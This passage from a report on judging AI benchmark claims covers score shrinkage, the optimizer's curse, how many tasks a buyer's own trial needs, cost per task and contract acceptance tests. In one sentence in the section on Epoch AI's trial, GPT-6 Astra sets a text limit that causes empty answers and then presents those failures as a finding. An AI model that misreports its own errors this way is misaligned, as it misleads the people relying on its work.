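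*m* + [*τ*² / (*τ*² + *s*²)] × (*x* − *m*).

The fraction is the weight the measurement deserves. It is close to 1 for a precise score and close to 0 for a very uncertain one. Suppose that *m* is 78 and *τ* is 4, which are two more assumptions:

- **A:** the weight is 16 / (16 + 11.25) = 0.59, and the estimate is 78 + 0.59 × 4.9 = 80.9.
- **B:** the weight is 16 / (16 + 2.25) = 0.88, and the estimate is 78 + 0.88 × 4 = 81.5.

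B now ranks above A, whose chance of being better has fallen to 41%. The discount lowers A's score more than B's because A's score is less certain. Changing the assumptions one at a time shows that the result depends heavily on them.

| Change to the assumptions | A | B | Chance that A is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.9 | 81.5 | 41% |
| Usual score 74 | 79.2 | 81.0 | 27% |
| Usual score 82 | 82.5 | 82.0 | 57% |
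| Standard deviation of true scores 2 | 79.3 | 80.6 | 27% |
| Standard deviation of true scores 8 | 82.2 | 81.9 | 54% |
| Spread of developers' excess 1 | 82.1 | 81.5 | 60% |
| Spread of developers' excess 6 | 79.4 | 81.5 | 29% |

B comes out ahead only if the usual score is below about 80 and the spread of developers' excess is above about 2. The second condition is doubtful for a simple test. Among the seven developers whose GPQA Diamond scores Epoch AI re-ran, the standard deviation of the gap was only about 1.0, and with that figure A stays ahead. A spread of 3 or more makes sense for tests in which a model acts over many steps, because the harness alone can move those scores by several points.

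Most of A's loss comes from the buyer not knowing how its developer ran the test, rather than from the average gap of 1.1. Even if the buyer didn't subtract that gap, shrinkage would bring A down to 81.5, level with B.

A buyer can base the prior on outsiders' scores for current systems of the same type and price. Scores from two years ago would pull the estimate for every new model down too far. Statisticians often estimate the prior from the same group of results they want to correct, an approach called hierarchical Bayesian analysis. But Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, warn that the resulting estimates are sensitive to the choice of prior, arguably most of all when somebody has already picked out the winners. Their remedy, designed for online experiments at Meta, lets the amount of shrinkage vary between experiments.

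A's chance is between 27% and 60% in every row of the table. The company cannot choose between the two systems from the published scores alone, so it should shortlist both.

### The optimizer's curse

Even if every developer published one honest run, a buyer who picked the highest score would tend to be disappointed. Smith and Winkler (2006) explained in *The Optimizer's Curse* that even when each estimate is right on average, the option with the highest estimate is more likely than the others to be overestimated. A developer exploits the same effect when it publishes its best run, but here the buyer causes it by picking the highest score.

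Their illustration has three options, each measured with an error that has a standard deviation of 1. The first column of the table shows how much better each option truly is than the next.

| True gap between neighbouring options | Average overestimate of the option chosen | Chance of choosing the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

These figures come from a correction that Smith and Winkler issued in 2007, after a reader found a mistake in their simulation. The original paper gave an overestimate of only 0.22 for a gap of 1. With test noise of 1.5 points, the highest-scoring of three equally good systems is overrated by 0.85 × 1.5, or about 1.3 points.

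Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured the effect on AI leaderboards. They repeatedly drew a random subset of a benchmark's tasks, ranked the models on it, and recorded how much higher the winner scored on the subset than on the full benchmark. They then scaled this excess to the benchmark's full size to estimate how much luck had raised the leader's score. On SWE-bench Verified, with 173 models and 500 tasks, the correction lowered the two tied leaders from 79.2% to 78.3%. Of the 13 increases in that benchmark's top score in 2025, 7 were smaller than this 0.9-point correction. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

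To check the method, Xu and colleagues ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them on the other half. The average error in the leader's score was 2.38 points without the correction and 0.73 with it. The method corrects only for luck in the choice of tasks. It cannot detect contamination or a harness that inflates scores, and both can matter more on a benchmark as heavily used as SWE-bench Verified.

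Xu and colleagues' grouping of models may be more useful to a buyer than their corrected scores. Thirteen of the 173 models share the top tier because the test cannot reliably rank them, so a buyer can reasonably choose among them by price. For benchmark designers, they also give a rule that the leader's expected luck varies inversely with the square root of the number of tasks. Cutting it from 0.9 points to 0.5 would take about 1,600 tasks instead of 500.

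Shrinkage, which Smith and Winkler call "disciplined skepticism", is the usual correction for the optimizer's curse. If the prior is right, the shrunken score is the average true score of all systems with the same evidence, so a buyer who picks the highest one will not be disappointed on average. In the simulations of *Valuing Winners* (2026), correcting the winner's score helped when the options were nearly tied or the samples were small, but often made the estimate worse when one option was clearly ahead. A buyer doesn't need to correct the score of a system that leads by 15 points on a large test.

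### Objections to a discount

A uniform discount is unfair to an honest developer. If A's developer ran the test once, in the outsider's set-up, A's score of 84 needs no correction, and the company has marked A down for what other developers do. This objection applies mainly to the 1.1 points. The larger penalty comes from the spread of 3, which the developer can reduce by publishing its harness, its settings and the number of runs. If that disclosure persuaded the company to use a spread of 1, A would rise from 80.9 to 82.1 and overtake B. Buyers should therefore tie the discount to missing information and tell developers which disclosures would reduce it.

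The average gap is also poorly known, and it comes from a single multiple-choice test, so it may not apply to coding agents or legal questions. Inflation was uneven in the antidepressant trials, which is a reason not to use one figure for everything. A buyer that has matched pairs for its own kind of benchmark should use those instead. Otherwise, it should try several values, as in the table above, and distrust any ranking that changes.

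Developers may also adapt. If buyers routinely deducted 1.1 points, a developer that publishes the best of five runs could switch to the best of fifty. With a run-to-run spread of 1.5 points, that would add about 1.6 points and more than cancel the deduction, while developers that reported an average would be at a disadvantage. Any fixed discount would soon become unreliable for this reason. It is safest to use one for drawing up a shortlist, where a small error does little harm, and to make the final choice with evidence that the developers don't control.

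### The buyer's own trial

A buyer who tries the systems on its own work can measure their performance directly instead of judging how far to trust a score. The trial should use a random sample of recent tasks. If staff pick tasks from memory, they will tend to remember the hard or amusing ones, and the results will not predict performance in an ordinary week. A public body should also include rare but serious cases and report those results separately.

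The company should test the product it would actually buy, with the same subscription, host, safeguards and default effort setting. It may need permission first. Stenstrom and colleagues scored the same open model through several hosts and withheld one host's name because its terms of service prohibit benchmarking. They also found that leaving failed responses out of the scores changed the systems' ranking. The company should therefore count refusals, timeouts and empty replies as failures, as an employee waiting for an answer would.

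Candidates usually need some adjustment before the trial, such as better instructions or example answers. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* that if the tasks used for this tuning also produce the final score, the winning set-up's score overstates how well it will do on new work. In their experiments, reusing tasks this way could change the conclusion about whether tuning had helped at all. The company can tune every candidate on, say, 40 tasks, freeze the instructions, and keep the other tasks for scoring.

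Graders should not know which system produced which answer. Somebody else can remove names and tell-tale formatting and shuffle the order, and a second person should regrade a sample to show how far the marks depend on the grader. None of the candidates should do the grading. Epoch AI found that models preferred their own output to better human work, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

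The company should record the cost of every task, because systems of similar quality can differ enormously in price. In June 2026 the computer scientist Dawn Song, quoted in *AI #172*, gave the costs of three systems that performed about equally well on a test of professional work. Claude Fable 5 cost about $15.70 per task, GPT-5.5 about $3.80 and Composer 2.5 about $1.33. The useful figure for a buyer is

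price per task + failure rate × cost of a failure.

Suppose that on the company's work, a system that costs $3.80 per task fails 20% of the time and one that costs $1.33 fails 30% of the time. If each failure costs $10 to fix, the average total per task is $5.80 for the first system and $4.33 for the second, so the less accurate system is cheaper overall. The more accurate system is cheaper only if a failure costs more than about $25 to fix.

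### How many tasks a trial needs

Both systems should attempt the same tasks. Tasks that both pass or both fail then cancel out, and only the disagreements separate the systems. Let *d* be the share of tasks on which one system passes and the other fails, and *δ* the difference between their success rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs about

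*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*d* − *δ*²) / *δ*².

The 1.96 sets the significance level and the 0.84 sets the 80% chance. For an 8-point difference between systems that disagree on 30% of tasks, this gives 7.85 × (0.30 − 0.0064) / 0.0064, or about 360 tasks. The better system alone would pass 19% of them, and the other alone would pass 11%. If the systems had success rates of 74% and 66% and each attempted a separate set of tasks, the company would need about 510 tasks for each.

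| Difference to detect | Systems disagree on 20% of tasks | On 30% | On 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 60 | 100 | 130 |
| 8 points | 240 | 360 | 480 |
| 5 points | 620 | 930 | 1,250 |

Smaller tests leave a lot of uncertainty. Stenstrom and colleagues compared two ways of serving one model on 128 tasks and got scores of 77.4 and 82.5. The interval around that 5-point difference ran from 0.1 to 10.6 points.

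Few companies can grade 360 tasks twice, and many don't need to. The formula sets a high standard of proof, which suits a company that would have to abandon a working system. A company that must pick one of two new systems at a similar price can choose whichever scores higher. With 50 tasks and a true difference of 8 points, it has an 18% chance of a statistically significant result, but about an 85% chance that the better system scores higher.

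A small trial can show which system is better much more reliably than it can rule out rare disasters. If a system completes 100 tasks without a serious error, its true rate of serious errors could still be 3%, by the rule of three.

### When a trial pays for itself

A trial has value only if it might change the decision. Suppose that the published scores leave the company indifferent between two systems, and that it expects their success rates on its own work to differ by an unknown amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of *σ*. Choosing the winner of a trial then raises the expected success rate by

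0.4 × *σ*² / √(*σ*² + *d* / *n*)

compared with choosing at random. Assume that *σ* is 8 points and *d* is 30%, that the company handles 50,000 tasks a year, and that each failure costs $4. One extra point of accuracy is then worth $2,000 a year. Assume also that grading an answer costs $10, so each task costs $20 for two systems.

| Tasks in the trial | Cost of grading | Expected saving per year | Net gain over two years |
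|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $1,000 | $4,600 | $8,200 |
| 100 | $2,000 | $5,300 | $8,500 |
| 360 | $7,200 | $6,000 | $4,800 |

The first 50 tasks bring most of the benefit. Going from 100 to 360 tasks adds about $700 a year in benefit and costs $5,200. A company that handles 2,000 tasks a year would save less than $250 a year even with the largest trial, so it should try both systems for an afternoon and take the cheaper one if it sees no clear difference. The calculation changes when errors affect other people, because a police force or hospital that priced a wrongful stop or a missed infection at $4 would badly undervalue its trial.

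### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI ran such a trial in public in October 2026, giving six models 11 tasks from its own work in five areas, including graphic design, data tools and research planning. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, each model got roughly the information a new employee would receive, a workspace, and one attempt per task without human help. Epoch then judged the results by the standards it applies to staff.

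Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece if an employee had submitted it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a text limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models being tested.

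In November, Epoch AI published results for six newer models. Hong reports that none met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. A buyer who relied on the index would have treated them as interchangeable. Epoch also gives recent models' index scores a margin of about 3 points on either side, so the scores are less exact than their decimals imply.

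However, a gap of 17 points on so few tasks is weak evidence. Suppose the November round also had 11 tasks, and the gap between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points. The 95% range for the true average gap would then run from about 0 to 34 points. Tasks from the same area probably favour the same model, which would widen the range further.

Another test from the same month put the two models in the opposite order. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, built its GDPx benchmark from 206 tasks supplied by 14 partners in fields such as chip design, law and finance. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. It calls Fable 5.2 "smart but expensive". SemiAnalysis deliberately left out industries such as government and real estate, where it expects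 the strongest models to matter less, so a town council can learn little from either test about its own correspondence.

Epoch's average also leaves out a result that many buyers would care about more. Before publishing in October, Epoch removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. An organisation should therefore look at the results for each type of task before the average, because it may find one job it can hand over now even if the system fails at the rest.

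### Turning a claim into an obligation

A good trial result shows how one version of a product performed in one week. To rely on that result for the length of a contract, the buyer needs terms that allow it to repeat the measurements and act on the findings.

An acceptance test makes payment depend on performance. The buyer and vendor agree on the type of task, the grading rules and a pass mark, and the buyer keeps the actual tasks secret. The pass mark should be below the vendor's claimed success rate to allow for chance variation. Suppose the vendor claims a success rate of 84% after seeing some sample tasks, and the test has 200 tasks.

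| True success rate | Chance of passing if the mark is 80% | If the mark is 84% |
|---|---|---|
| 84% | 95% | 55% |
| 80% | 54% | 9% |
| 75% | 6% | Under 1% |

With a pass mark of 84%, a vendor that told the exact truth would fail almost half the time and would be wise to refuse the test. Lowering the mark to 80% makes the honest vendor fairly safe, while a vendor whose product succeeds only 75% of the time will still nearly always fail. The vendor's claim must be about the buyer's own kind of task rather than a public benchmark, because a product may have earned its benchmark score honestly and still fail at reading contracts.

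The contract should also require the vendor to give notice before changing the model, the safeguards or the default settings, and to provide access to the new version during the notice period. The 30 days in GSA's draft clause would be enough to repeat a test of 200 tasks if the tasks and graders are ready. Without early access, the buyer learns about a change only after its staff have started using the new version.

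Re-testing takes less work than the first trial because the buyer already has the tasks and the old answers. If the results of the old and new versions differ on 20% of tasks, about 240 tasks are enough to detect an 8-point fall four times out of five. The vendor's servers receive the questions each time, so the buyer should replace some of them regularly. The contract must explicitly allow the buyer to re-test and to share the results with other buyers, and should override any general terms that forbid benchmarking.

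These rights are of little use unless the buyer can leave. The contract should specify what happens after a failed test. For example, the vendor could have a month to fix the product, and if it doesn't, the buyer could end the contract without penalty, get a refund, and receive its data in a usable form. A small firm that cannot negotiate any of this can still pay monthly, keep its instructions and test tasks outside the vendor's product, and check once a year that a second system could take over the work.
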